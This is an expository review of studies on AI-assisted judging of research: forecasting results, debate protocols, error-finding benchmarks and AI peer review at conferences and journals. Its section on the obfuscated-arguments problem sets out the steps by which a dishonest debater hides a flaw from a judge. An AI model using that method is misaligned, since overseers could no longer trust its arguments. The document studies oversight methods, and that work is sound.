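Chakravorti and colleagues take a more favourable view because the mixed markets' prices were at least as close to the outcomes as the agents' prices in four of six fields. The mixed markets' average error was 0.45, compared with 0.47 for the agents, but pricing every claim at 50% would have given an error of 0.50. Neither result gives much support for the combination. The agents also gave no reasons, so participants could learn only from the price. A language model that could explain a paper's weaknesses would help in a different way.

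### Predicting which machine-learning method wins

Machine-learning experiments often compare methods directly, so their results can be used to check predictions. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, collected pairs of methods that a published paper had tested on the same benchmarks, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to ignore its safety training. The task was to read descriptions of both methods and predict which had won on more benchmarks. The recorded result shows which method did better in that paper, but not whether the benchmarks were good or the comparison was fair to the older method.

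The researchers recruited 25 specialists in language processing, assigned five to each of five topics, and gave them 45 pairs. About two-thirds had published on their assigned topic. The specialists spent an average of nine minutes on each prediction.

| Predictor | Correct out of 45 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of five experts | 22 | 48.9% |
| Best expert on each topic, chosen afterwards | 27 | 60.0% |
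| Fine-tuned GPT-4.1 with a literature search | 29 | 64.4% |

The experts agreed with their own majority 75% of the time, but five people voting by coin toss would do so 69% of the time, because each person's own vote counts toward the majority. A non-expert who learned to reproduce these experts' verdicts would have learned almost nothing about which method worked.

The model's lead on these 45 pairs is uncertain, and it beat the best experts by only two pairs. Its 77% score on the full test set of 1,585 pairs is much more reliable. Before fine-tuning (extra training, here on 6,000 earlier comparisons), GPT-4.1 scored about 52%. The fine-tuned system got 21 of 33 unpublished pairs right, or 63.6%. That sample is too small to rule out luck, and because each pair compared a new idea with a baseline, someone who always picked the baseline might also have done well.

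This system would be seriously limited as an assistant because the version that predicted well gave verdicts without arguments. A non-expert could accept or ignore a verdict but would have no reasoning to check. Wen and colleagues describe the system as a black box, and GPT-4.1 scored 48% when trained to write out its reasoning before each prediction. A later paper, *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), reports that small fine-tuned models can match or beat leading general-purpose ones at this kind of task, which suggests that specialised training still matters.

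### Predicting neuroscience results

Language models also beat experts at identifying real neuroscience results. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024), Luo, Rechardt and colleagues built a test called BrainBench from 200 recent journal abstracts. Each question showed the real abstract beside a version with substantially different results, and participants had to pick the real one. The 171 neuroscientists were right 63.4% of the time, and the 15 models averaged 81.4%.

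Human accuracy rose slightly, to 66.2%, when the researchers counted only answers from people in the top fifth for self-rated expertise on that question. The models did much worse when they saw only the altered sentences, so they were probably using the background and methods as well. The researchers also found no sign that the models had memorised the abstracts.

People and models found different questions hard, with a correlation in difficulty of only 0.15, compared with 0.75 between one model and another. Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025) used this difference to improve predictions in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*. They combined human and model answers to 100 BrainBench questions with a formula that gave more weight to confident answers. Adding a human expert improved every combination of models, even though the models were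 more accurate than the expert.

The experts had answered without seeing the models' answers. This may explain why the result looks so different from that of Recchia and colleagues' experiment, where people who read GPT-4's answer and then did their own research scored no better than GPT-4. Keeping the judgements separate preserves whatever the person knows that the model doesn't. The benefit could be much smaller for non-experts, because someone who is guessing has nothing to add. The formula also needs past questions with known answers to set its weights.

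### Research ideas before and after someone tries them

Expert ratings of a proposal can also change once the work is done. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to each carry out a different research idea that experts had rated in an earlier study. People had written 19 of the ideas and an AI system had generated 24. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each, and could change experimental details but not the central method. Then 58 expert reviewers, who didn't know where the ideas came from, rated the resulting papers and code.

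| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Before the projects began, experts rated the AI ideas significantly higher than the human ideas on all four measures. Afterwards, the human ideas scored higher on all four, but with only 43 projects, these differences weren't significant. The AI ideas' scores did fall significantly more than the human ideas' scores.

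The early ratings also poorly predicted how individual ideas would score later. The correlation between an idea's early and later overall scores was 0.16 for human ideas and −0.09 for AI ideas. With so few projects, the true correlations could be moderately positive or negative, and noise in the reviews pushes them towards zero. Still, a laboratory choosing which of these ideas to fund would have had little reason to rely on the early ratings.

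The reviewers' comments help explain the change. At the proposal stage, many reviewers assumed the method would work, and one wrote that the paper's value depended entirely on the experimental results. Reviewers of the finished projects could see the results, and also noticed missing comparisons, unsuitable measures and high computing costs.

Some plans had been unrealistic. In one AI proposal, the plan was to have native speakers and cultural experts rate a model's output, which a reviewer thought could be a major contribution. The person who carried it out used an AI grader instead, and a later reviewer doubted the results because no people had checked them. Si and colleagues found six AI ideas with this kind of substitution, but excluding those ideas didn't change the main conclusions.

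The later scores are still expert opinions. The effectiveness score comes closest to a known outcome, since reviewers could compare the method's results with those of competing methods. The AI ideas' one-point drop in novelty is harder to explain, because carrying out an idea doesn't change whether someone has published it before. Different reviewers or disappointing results may have influenced those scores.

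### A small gap to close, and experts who may not be the limit

The table lists the main figures. Those in the first row come from different sets of claims, so their ordering is only rough.

| What people predicted | Non-experts | Experts | AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social-science replications | 59%, or 67% with the strength of the evidence | 68% to 73% | 63% (median in the competition's second round) |
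| Which machine-learning method won | Not tested | 48.9% | 64.4% |
| Neuroscience results | Not tested | 63.4% | 81.4% |

The gap between experts and laypeople may be small. Telling laypeople the strength of the evidence closed 57% of the gap if experts predict 73% of replications correctly, but 89% if experts predict 68% correctly. Neither expert figure is known to within ten points, so the share of the gap closed means very little. The calculation doesn't work at all for the machine-learning study, because experts did slightly worse than a non-expert would be expected to do by guessing.

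Second, experts may be a poor upper bound. On BrainBench, models score above both non-experts and experts instead of between them. A non-expert who guessed would score 50%, and one who copied an average model would score 81.4%, closing 234% of the gap between guessing and the experts without using any judgement. In replication forecasting, models may still fall between non-experts and experts, though only a few points separate each group from the next.

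A known outcome partly solves the second problem, because a study can measure everyone against what happened instead of against experts. Perfect accuracy is unrealistic, since results depend partly on chance. But the fine-tuned model's 77% shows that the descriptions contained much more useful information than the study's experts used.

Expertise may still matter for evaluating research. In the machine-learning and neuroscience studies, people predicted results from short descriptions, without the data or the code. Reviewing a finished experiment is a different skill, and the experts in Si and colleagues' study found many more faults once they could see the finished work. Specialists may be far better than laypeople at finding such faults, just as they were far better at answering the GPQA science questions, even if neither group can predict which idea will succeed.

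## Does assistance still work when a conclusion rests on many steps?

A finished paper gives a reviewer more to work with than a proposal does, but it also has many more steps that could be wrong. If its conclusion depends on thirty steps, one wrong step can invalidate it. An assistant that is right about most steps can still leave the reviewer unsure whether the paper as a whole is sound.

Research on debate suggests that it offers some protection against errors in a long argument, mainly when the conclusion would still hold if a few steps were wrong. In the tests closest to research, AI critics find many of the errors in a text but have the most trouble noticing what is missing.

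### One passage or many steps

One question from QuALITY, the reading test used in most of the debate experiments, asks why a character called Syme accepted a mission. The right answer is that he expected to collect a reward along the way. If the story has a passage in which Syme considers the offer, a debater can quote it and the judge needs little else. According to *L-Eval* (2023), a set of tests for models that read long documents, most QuALITY questions can be solved with paragraphs extracted from the text.

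Pang, Parrish and colleagues found in *QuALITY* (2021) that answering a question usually takes more than a sentence or two of the text. They asked people who had read the whole text how much of it each question required. These readers chose "only a sentence or two" 19% of the time for the harder half of the questions and 26% of the time for the easier half. About a quarter of the time, they thought a question needed at least a third of the text. These ratings are rough because the raters often disagreed. But even the most demanding question is about one text that the debaters can read in full, and in the debate experiments software could verify their quotations from it.

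The paper about training a language model to be more honest depends on several kinds of evidence. For each kind, the table gives an invented flaw and what a software engineer would need in order to find it.

| Part of the paper | Flaw that would overturn the conclusion | What checking it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Test questions also appear in the training data | A text search |
| Code | The scoring program counts refusals to answer as honest answers | Reading the program and trying a few cases |
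| Statistics | The reported average doesn't match the raw scores | Recomputing it |
| Repeatability | The improvement came from one lucky training run | Training the model again several times |
| Controls | Any extra training would have raised the scores, and nobody tested this | Knowing which comparison is missing, then running it |
| Interpretation | The tests measure politeness more than honesty | Knowing how such tests fail |

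As with the programming problems earlier, an assistant helps most where the engineer can confirm what it points out. Here, the engineer can do that for the data, the code and the arithmetic. Repeating the training might take as many resources as the original experiment, and the engineer needs background knowledge even to recognise a problem with the controls or the interpretation.

Searching the data or recomputing an average is a local check, which examines one step and whatever it directly depends on. A paper can pass every local check and still be wrong. Noticing a missing control is a global check, because the reviewer has to work out what the conclusion needs and compare that with the whole paper.

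Researchers often deliberately limit automated checkers to local checks. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes using a language model to check published machine-learning papers for mathematical errors, contradictions and miscalculations. The researchers told it not to comment on experimental design or novelty. This limits the checker to objective mistakes, but counting these mistakes does little to show whether the experiments could support the papers' conclusions.

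### Thirty steps: an illustration

Suppose a paper has 30 load-bearing steps, each with a 2% chance of being wrong. These numbers are only an illustration. If the flaws are independent, the probability that the paper is sound is:

0.98³⁰ ≈ 55%

An assisted judge examines every step and gives the paper a clean report if none looks wrong. The judge catches a share *c* of the flaws and wrongly flags 2% of the sound steps. Any given step is sound and unflagged with probability 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.9604, and flawed but unflagged with probability 0.02 × (1 − *c*). After a clean report, then:

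Probability that the paper is sound = (0.9604 ÷ (0.9604 + 0.02 × (1 − *c*)))³⁰

If the judge catches 90% of flaws, a clean report raises the probability from 55% to 94%. If the judge catches only 30%, the probability rises to 65%, which is not much better than with no review.

Both judges flag at least one step in 45% of *sound* papers, because small chances of a false alarm add up over 30 steps. A laboratory that rejected every flagged paper would therefore reject nearly half of its sound papers. It would do better to send the flagged steps to an expert. The judge raises only about 0.6 false alarms per paper on average, so the expert would need little time if the steps are easy to settle.

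These judges would need to be very accurate by the standards of the question-answering experiments. On a test with equal numbers of sound and flawed steps, the better judge would score 94%, while the people judging Khan and colleagues' debates scored 88%. A judge who was right about 88% of sound steps and 88% of flawed ones would wrongly flag at least one step in 98% of sound papers.

### When errors go together

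The calculation assumes that a flaw in one step makes a flaw in another no more likely, and that the judge's mistakes are equally unrelated. It also assumes that all steps are equally likely to be wrong and equally easy to check. Real papers and judges probably violate all of these assumptions, with very different effects:

| Situation | Sound before review | Sound after a clean report |
|---|---|---|
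| Independent errors, judge catches 90% of flaws | 55% | 94% |
| Independent errors, judge catches 30% | 55% | 65% |
| All flaws in a careless fifth of papers, judge catches 30% | 81% | 91% |
| Half of the flaws in three steps the judge can't assess, judge catches all others | 54% | 73% |
| Three judges who each catch 30% and miss different flaws independently | 55% | 80% |
| Three judges who each catch 30% and make identical mistakes | 55% | 65% |

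Review is easier when flaws are concentrated in a few papers. If a fifth of papers have a 10% chance of error at each step and the rest have no errors, the average is still 2%, but the flawed fifth contain three flaws each on average. Even a weak judge will probably notice one of them.

Blind spots are more dangerous. A judge might check 27 of a paper's 30 steps perfectly but be unable to assess the other three, which concern controls and interpretation. If flaws were equally common in every step, a clean report would mean a 94% chance that the paper is sound. If half of all flaws were in those three steps, the chance would be only 73%. In both cases, the judge would catch 90% of the errors in a test that spread them evenly over the steps.

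Additional judges help only to the extent that they miss different errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several language models and two commercial reviewing tools. The best system caught 71 errors and all of them together caught 93, so the systems missed partly different errors. Running the same model three times caught no additional errors. Pooling judges also combines their false alarms, which Litvak did not measure. In the illustration, three independent judges would flag 84% of sound papers between them.

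### An argument with a flaw nobody can find

So far the flaws have been honest mistakes. A debater who is trying to win may do something worse, and build an argument whose flaw its opponent can't locate. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, described this as the obfuscated-arguments problem after running debates on physics questions with human debaters and judges. The dishonest debater proceeds roughly as follows:

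1. Start with an answer to defend, which may be wrong.
2. Choose a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right, and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. It should be substantial enough to support the answer.
3. Argue that this claim is true and that the answer follows from it.
4. Defend the claim in the same way, with further claims, and keep going. Eventually the debater is either defending something true or has gathered enough false claims to support the wrong answer.

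Neither the debater nor the opponent knows which claims are false. An honest opponent may be sure that the conclusion is wrong, but can say only that each step has a small chance of containing the mistake. A dishonest opponent could say the same about a long argument that is sound. The judge can't tell the two situations apart, because whichever step the judge inspects will almost always be correct.

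Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a very large number known to be a product of smaller numbers that nobody has identified. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors below some value X and none above X. A quick mathematical test proves that at least one of these claims is false, but an opponent who could always identify a false one could also find the factors. This trick would probably fail, because the honest debater could explain why finding factors is much harder than testing whether they exist. In the physics debates, they found no similar way to expose the dishonest argument.

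Researchers had expected to solve the problem by letting the debaters choose which part of an argument to examine. This works when the honest debater knows where the flaw is, as a debater who has read the story often does in a QuALITY debate. If neither debater knows, they can only search at random. If an argument has 1,000 final claims and one mistake, a debate that examines one claim has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it.

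Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust an argument if it is short enough for someone to find a single flaw, or robust enough that only many flaws together would overturn it. This excludes some good arguments. In one honest physics argument, they had written out around 30 claims and were less than halfway through the reasoning, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% sure of a final claim to decide correctly. They add that an expert can be justifiably confident without being able to write out a case that a layperson could check step by step. Their evidence comes from a small number of human debates, so it shows that the problem can arise but not how often AI debaters would cause it.

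### Making the prover locate the mistake

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) propose a protocol in which the honest critic doesn't have to find the flaw. One AI, the prover, makes the argument. The other, the estimator, only has to say how likely each part of it is to be true:

1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is right. The prover earns points if the two agree.
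2. The prover breaks the answer into a few subclaims and says whether the estimator's probability was too high, too low or about right.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims. If these imply a different probability for the original claim, the prover gains points for having predicted the direction of the change and loses points for having predicted the opposite.
4. The prover chooses one subclaim, and they repeat the process on it. Each round is worth more than the one before.
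5. In the last round, a person judges a claim small enough to check directly. The prover scores according to how far the estimator was from the person's verdict, again only if it predicted the direction.

A prover can't exploit a flaw that it can't find itself. Suppose it offers five subclaims, one of which is false, and neither the prover nor the estimator can tell which. The estimator can give each a 20% chance of being false. The prover picks one, which is probably true, so the estimator is off by only 20 points. If the prover hides a flaw the same way in the next round, the error shrinks to about 4 points.

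Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover with a suitable argument can expect a minimum score whatever the estimator does. They also prove that for any dishonest prover, there is an estimator that needs not much more computation and limits the prover's average score roughly in proportion to how often its answers are right. If training finds the best strategies for both, the prover will answer nearly all questions correctly.

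A suitable argument must meet two conditions. The prover must be able to answer every subclaim that might come up, and the argument must be stable, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. If each subclaim's probability of being wrong is at most ε, the conclusion's probability of being wrong is at most ρ × ε, where ρ is a fixed number. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies find effective. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are.

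If a conclusion needs all of its subclaims, ρ by definition equals the number of subclaims, which removes most of the protocol's advantage. A debate of *d* rounds with *q* subclaims in each needs about ρᵈ attempts to produce a useful training signal, compared with *q*ᵈ if the critic challenges subclaims at random. With five subclaims and four rounds, a robust argument with a ρ of 2 needs 16 attempts, while one in which every subclaim is necessary needs 625, the same as with random challenges. The honesty paper would be a better candidate for this protocol if it reported several separate tests of honesty than if its conclusion depended on a single test.

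The protocol tends to reject unstable arguments, even sound ones. Rejecting a sound argument is safer than accepting a flawed one, but a laboratory could lose good work this way, especially long mathematical proofs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest verifying the mathematical parts with software and using debate for the rest.

The proof shows that a good estimator exists by describing a procedure that nobody could run, because it would need to know the true answers. The estimator's workload grows about eightfold with each extra subclaim in a round, so a 30-step paper would have to be split into a few parts, and each of these split again. The person in the last round also has to judge correctly, which would be difficult if the dispute were about whether a test measures honesty. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave training experiments with language models to future work.

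An earlier preprint of their own paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong. Three of the current co-authors found the mistake and corrected the definition.

### Solutions with the errors marked

In most oversight experiments, a judge who rejects a wrong answer gets credit even for objecting to the wrong thing. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *FindTheFlaws*, wanted to know whether critics find the actual error. They assembled five datasets of long solutions, some correct and some flawed, with information from experts about where the errors are or what is wrong:

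- **Adversarial MedQA** contains language models' answers to difficult medical exam questions.
- **GPQA Diamond Plus** contains step-by-step solutions to graduate-level science questions, including flawed ones that experts wrote.
- **Modified TheoremQA** contains solutions to problems that involve mathematical and scientific theorems.
- **Python650** contains programs, along with arguments that they are correct or incorrect.
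- **CELS** contains answers about law, surgery and the invented language Lojban, with a verdict on each sentence.

They tested eight language models from 2024 and 2025 on two tasks. The first was to say whether a solution, or a sentence in it, was correct. The second was to identify the error in flawed solutions. Another language model decided whether the answer matched the expert's. The table shows the best result on the second task.

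| Dataset | Best model | Comparison | Source of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial MedQA | 80% | 34% | One clinician |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | 69% | 79% | A model that could also see the correct solution |
| Modified TheoremQA | 87% | 91% | A model that could also see the correct solution |
| Python650, arguments with a wrong verdict | 77% | 60% | Human experts |
| Python650, faulty arguments with a right verdict | 40% | 26% | Human experts |
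| CELS law | 82% | 59% | Human experts |
| CELS Lojban | 87% | 87% | One expert |
| CELS surgery | 82% | 85% | Majority of three clinicians |

The best models matched or beat human experts on most of these tasks, and current models probably do better. But some models were much better at detecting that something was wrong than at identifying what it was. GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at telling correct science solutions from flawed ones, but worse at identifying the errors. A reviewer who received GPT-4o's criticism might reach the right verdict for a bad reason.

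Everyone did worst on arguments that reached the right verdict about a program through faulty reasoning. Experts also disagreed about these arguments, so some may be ambiguous. The same difficulty arises in research when a paper's claim is true but its evidence doesn't support it, because a critic who knows the claim is true has less reason to look for the fault.

*FindTheFlaws* is closer to research than QuALITY is, because finding its errors takes expertise and the critic has to identify a particular mistake in a chain of reasoning. But the questions have known answers, and the CELS solutions are only 10 to 13 sentences long. Recchia and colleagues tested only the critics and didn't measure whether a non-expert who read the criticism could tell a real error from an invented one, which is what an assisted judge has to do.

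### Whole papers and missing controls

In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) used full research papers instead of short solutions. They had language models insert 713 errors, each designed to invalidate a key claim, into papers from the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning. They then tested five models as critics, including the two that had inserted the errors. The best, GPT-5, ranked the faulty passage among its three most suspicious only 19% of the time and among its top ten 39% of the time. A reviewer who checked all ten passages would usually find no planted error, though some might contain mistakes that were already in the paper.

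Litvak's more recent result, 71 of 100 errors found, looks much better, but the tasks differ. The best system made 512 comments on ten papers, about 51 per paper, and nobody checked how many of the other comments were valid. Litvak also spread the errors evenly across categories and doesn't know how common each kind is in real papers. The illustration with the three unchecked steps shows why this matters.

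All seven errors that no system caught were omissions. In one paper, Litvak deleted the details of preregistration (a public record of the plan made before the study) and the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without these, readers can't rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and kept the best. Litvak thinks a careful reviewer would have raised this. A critic that looks only for false statements can miss these omissions, because every remaining sentence may be true.

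*FindTheFlaws* doesn't cover most omissions either, since its experts mark errors in written reasoning. A control that nobody ran is harder to spot than Litvak's deletions, which removed descriptions of things the researchers had done. In the honesty paper, the missing control might be a model that received the same amount of extra training on ordinary text. Without it, nobody can tell whether the new method made the model more honest or any further training would have raised its scores.

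The debate rules that Barnes and Christiano tested let a debater object that the other side's claims, even if all true, fail to support its answer. An assistant could also give the engineer a list of controls that such a paper should include, which turns part of the global check into a search for specific items. The list would help only with omissions someone had anticipated, and the engineer would still have to decide whether a missing item overturns the conclusion or weakens it.

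## What has happened when AI assistance was tried on judging research?

Most trials of AI in research evaluation either gave AI assistance to qualified reviewers or compared AI-written reviews with human ones. A sandwiching study needs non-experts who are assisted by AI. The trials at two large AI conferences, an expert assessment of reviews of Nature-family papers and a comparison at a Harvard reviewing service all lacked that group. They therefore can't be used to calculate how much of the gap between non-experts and experts AI assistance closes, but they do show how often an AI's criticisms of a paper are right and how much qualified reviewers use them.

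The trials also measured different things. Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026) point out in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* that researchers have no universally accepted standard for a good review. The conference trials relied on readers' ratings, and in the Harvard comparison, judges said which review was better. The Nature-family assessment was the only one in which experts checked whether each criticism was correct. None of these trials measured whether the final verdicts on papers became more accurate.

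### Feedback to reviewers at ICLR 2025

ICLR, the machine-learning conference whose scores Jiang and Ng used, received 11,603 submissions in 2025. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers chose at random which of the conference's reviews would get AI feedback. An hour after a reviewer submitted one of these reviews, an AI system checked each comment in it for certain kinds of problem and posted suggestions. The reviewer knew that an AI had written the suggestions and could revise the review or ignore them. The system gave feedback on more than 20,000 reviews, once each, and had no further exchange with the reviewers.

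About 27% of the reviewers who received feedback revised their reviews. According to PCtipp's *KI beurteilt wissenschaftliche Arbeiten besser*, a German-language news report, they adopted more than 12,000 suggestions, and the revised reviews were typically 80 words longer than those in the control group. Other experts, who didn't know which reviews had used AI feedback, found the AI-assisted ones clearer and more informative. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) reports that reviewers were also more active in the later discussion with the papers' authors.

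Nearly three-quarters of the reviewers changed nothing, though. Revising was optional, and conscientious reviewers may have been more likely to do it. If so, the difference between revised reviews and the control group reflects both who chose to revise and the effect of the feedback.

A review can also become more informative without becoming more accurate. Suppose someone reviewing the paper about training a more honest language model writes that the experiments are weak, then adds after feedback that the experiments should include a larger model. The revised review is longer and gives the researchers something to act on, but the reviewer has still missed that the experiments lack a control that would overturn the conclusion.

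The reviewers wrote down their views before the AI commented, which probably protected their independence. But this kind of help depends on what the reviewer has already noticed. If a software engineer wrote nothing about controls, the AI would have had no comment on controls to improve. James Zou, a Stanford computer scientist who worked on the experiment, has also studied AI systems as reviewers in their own right. Stanford HAI's *AI's growing role as scientific peer reviewer* summarises his finding that AI is very good at spotting gaps, but judgement calls still need people.

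### An AI review for every paper at AAAI-26

The organisers of AAAI-26, another major AI conference, went further and added an AI-written review to each of the 22,977 papers that entered full review. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which examined each paper in five stages, covering its story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. The system could run code to test calculations and search the web for earlier work. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. Reviewing all the papers took less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper.

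The AI reviews were clearly labeled and contained no scores or recommendations. They appeared alongside at least two human reviews, and people made all the decisions.

Authors, reviewers and senior committee members then returned 5,834 survey responses, about 2,000 on AI reviews and 3,800 on human ones. They rated reviews on nine criteria, from −2 to 2. AI reviews scored higher on six, with the largest leads in identifying technical errors (0.67 points) and raising things the respondent hadn't considered (0.61). But respondents also thought AI reviews were more likely to overemphasise minor issues (by 0.38 points) and to contain technical errors of their own (by 0.22).

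Respondents volunteered, so people with strong opinions may be overrepresented. Authors, who received the reviews, favoured the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did. Some of the "human" reviews may also have been written with AI assistance. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* cites an analysis that found such assistance in at least 15.8% of the ICLR reviews it covered.

The committee members' answers are more relevant to oversight because these people had to judge the papers:

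| Statement about the AI review | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| It found concerns a human reviewer would have had difficulty catching | 46.6% | 21.3% |
| It overlooked points a human reviewer would probably have caught | 49.4% | 14.0% |
| It changed my evaluation or interpretation of the paper | 13.8% | 55.6% |

Nearly half thought the AI had found something difficult, but only about one in seven changed their evaluation. The problems it found may have been real but minor, or committee members may have trusted their own reading more. Nobody knows whether those who changed their minds made more accurate evaluations as a result. Every paper received an AI review, so the organisers had no control group for comparing decisions.

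Non-experts would probably change their minds more often, since they have less knowledge of their own to weigh against the AI's. In Rahman and colleagues' COVID-19 study, the consultants often persuaded people to give up correct answers.

The AAAI design resembles one of Wang and colleagues' proposals, that whoever criticises a paper shouldn't also turn the criticism into a recommendation. This separation prevents an AI from deciding a paper's fate directly, but it protects the verdict only if the person deciding can tell which criticisms matter. AAAI's respondents found the AI weakest at this kind of judgement. In their written comments on the AI reviews, they complained most often that the AI judged a paper's novelty, significance and impact poorly. An expert can ignore a trivial objection, but a non-expert given a long list of objections has to rank them without knowing the field.

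AI systems do well at finding errors that researchers plant in papers. Biswas and colleagues' system found 64% of 783 planted errors, compared with 43% for a single prompt. Geekweek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?*, a Polish news report, describes a preprint in which Claude Opus 5.5 found 96% of the errors in three medical papers, compared with 27% for human reviewers in 2008. However, nobody had asked those reviewers to list every error, and many may have stopped at the first fatal one.

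### Checking 2,960 criticisms one by one

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had specialists check each criticism in a review separately, whereas respondents to the AAAI survey gave their impressions of whole reviews. The researchers chose 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals that had public reviews and a public pre-review manuscript. Three AI systems reviewed the same manuscripts. They could read the supplementary files and any code, and search the web, but the researchers blocked the publishers' sites so that the systems couldn't find the published reviews.

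Then 45 scientists, matched to papers in their own subfields, spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms. They first decided whether each criticism was correct. They rated the significance of correct criticisms from 0 to 2, and for those with at least some significance, they decided whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. For each paper, they also picked the best and worst human reviewer.

| Reviewer | Correct | Average significance | Enough evidence | Top marks on all three |
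|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human on each paper | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Worst human on each paper | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

The AI systems made more mistakes than the best human reviewer, but their correct criticisms were more important on average. All three systems scored higher than the best human on the combined measure, though only GPT-5.2's lead is statistically significant (p = 0.009). When the scientists compared whole reviews, they judged GPT-5.2's to be as good as or better than the best human's on 48.6% of papers.

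The percentages are skewed in the AI systems' favor in one respect. The researchers allowed them at most five criticisms per paper, while human reviewers had no limit and made nearly nine on average. A reviewer who lists small problems as well as large ones will have a lower average significance, even if they find just as many large ones. The scientists gave top marks on all three measures to 544 of the best human reviewers' criticisms and 259 of GPT-5.2's (both counts include some criticisms that two scientists rated). So the best human reviewers made about twice as many excellent criticisms as GPT-5.2, along with a larger number of ordinary ones.

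Kim and colleagues think the limit of five criticisms per paper handicapped the AI, and they have some evidence. When they later let GPT-5.4 make up to 15, about 95% of its criticisms were still good, and the share of excellent human criticisms that it also raised rose from 27% to 42%. However, another AI did the rating in that test.

### What each kind of reviewer missed

Human and AI reviewers mostly raised different criticisms. An AI reviewer raised about 27% of the criticisms that a given human made, and a second human raised about 26% of them. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* summarises earlier work with GPT-4 that also found that AI comments overlapped with a human reviewer's about as much as another human's did.

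Together, the three AI systems raised 46% of the human criticisms and 59% of those that had received top marks. They commented on the same part of the paper as the human in 83% of cases, so they often commented on the right part without identifying the problem.

Human reviewers missed things too. About a quarter of the AI systems' criticisms were ones no human reviewer had raised. The scientists judged 82% of these to be correct and gave top marks to 48%. These criticisms tended to be somewhat less important than those that both humans and AI systems raised.

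The AI reviewers also repeated one another's criticisms more often than human reviewers did. Kim and colleagues paired every criticism in one review with every criticism in another review of the same paper. Two AI reviews made the same objection in about 21% of pairs, compared with about 3% for two human reviews. Asking three AI systems therefore brings fewer new ideas than asking three people. A non-expert might also take the same objection from all three systems as strong confirmation, when they may just share a tendency to raise it. GPT-5.4 sorted the pairs, so these figures depend on its judgment, which matched human labels 93% of the time in a trial.

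In their comments, the scientists praised the AI systems most for checking statistics and for reading the code that accompanied a paper, which many human reviewers lack the time to do. In one physics paper, GPT-5.2 found that the formula in the main text didn't match the algorithm and code. According to Kim and colleagues, no other reviewer had checked this.

The most common complaint, made in 54 of 260 comments on weaknesses, was that the AI didn't know what a field treats as normal. Another 46 comments were about its excessive or irrelevant demands, and 37 were about its claims that something was missing when the paper contained it.

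### Which of these mistakes could a non-expert catch?

About one in seven of GPT-5.2's criticisms was wrong or unclear, and an assisted non-expert would have to notice which ones were wrong. Two examples from Kim and colleagues' study suggest that some mistakes would be easy to notice and others very hard.

In a paper about future air pollution in China, Claude Opus 4.5 objected that the researchers hadn't corrected for a known bias in climate models, which underestimate fine-particle pollution there. The bias is real, but the paper describes a correction for it and gives the equation. A careful non-expert could find the correction by searching the paper for words such as "calibration" or "observed". That search resembles looking up a quotation in a QuALITY story, where assistance worked well.

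GPT-5.2 criticized a particle-physics paper for omitting details that an outsider would need to reproduce the analysis. A non-expert could confirm that the details were missing. But a specialist dismissed the criticism as irrelevant, because teams at CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, keep such details internally and nobody expects them in the paper. Checking would therefore make a non-expert more confident in a misleading criticism.

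GPT-4 misled Recchia and colleagues' participants in a similar way. The non-expert verifies that a fact is true, but the AI's mistake is in how much weight it gives that fact. A list of the field's customs might help, though someone experienced in the field would have to write it. Deferring to a custom could also be wrong. If everyone in a field keeps important details private, an outsider who objects may be right.

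A second AI could perhaps sort the criticisms for the non-expert. Kim and colleagues tested AI systems as raters and found that Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the scientists about whether a criticism was correct 87.9% of the time, while two scientists agreed with each other 85.8% of the time. This is weak evidence that the AI can identify incorrect criticisms, because most of the criticisms were correct. The scientists' agreement figures imply that each called roughly 89% of them correct, so a rater that approved every criticism would have agreed with the scientists about 89% of the time without identifying any incorrect ones.

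The scientists often disagreed about which criticisms were wrong, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.28 for correctness. Kim and colleagues prefer a different statistic, which showed high agreement (0.82), because kappa can be misleadingly low when nearly every item falls in the same category. But a sandwiching study would depend on the rare wrong criticisms, which a non-expert should reject. Two scientists gave the same rating for significance only 60% of the time.

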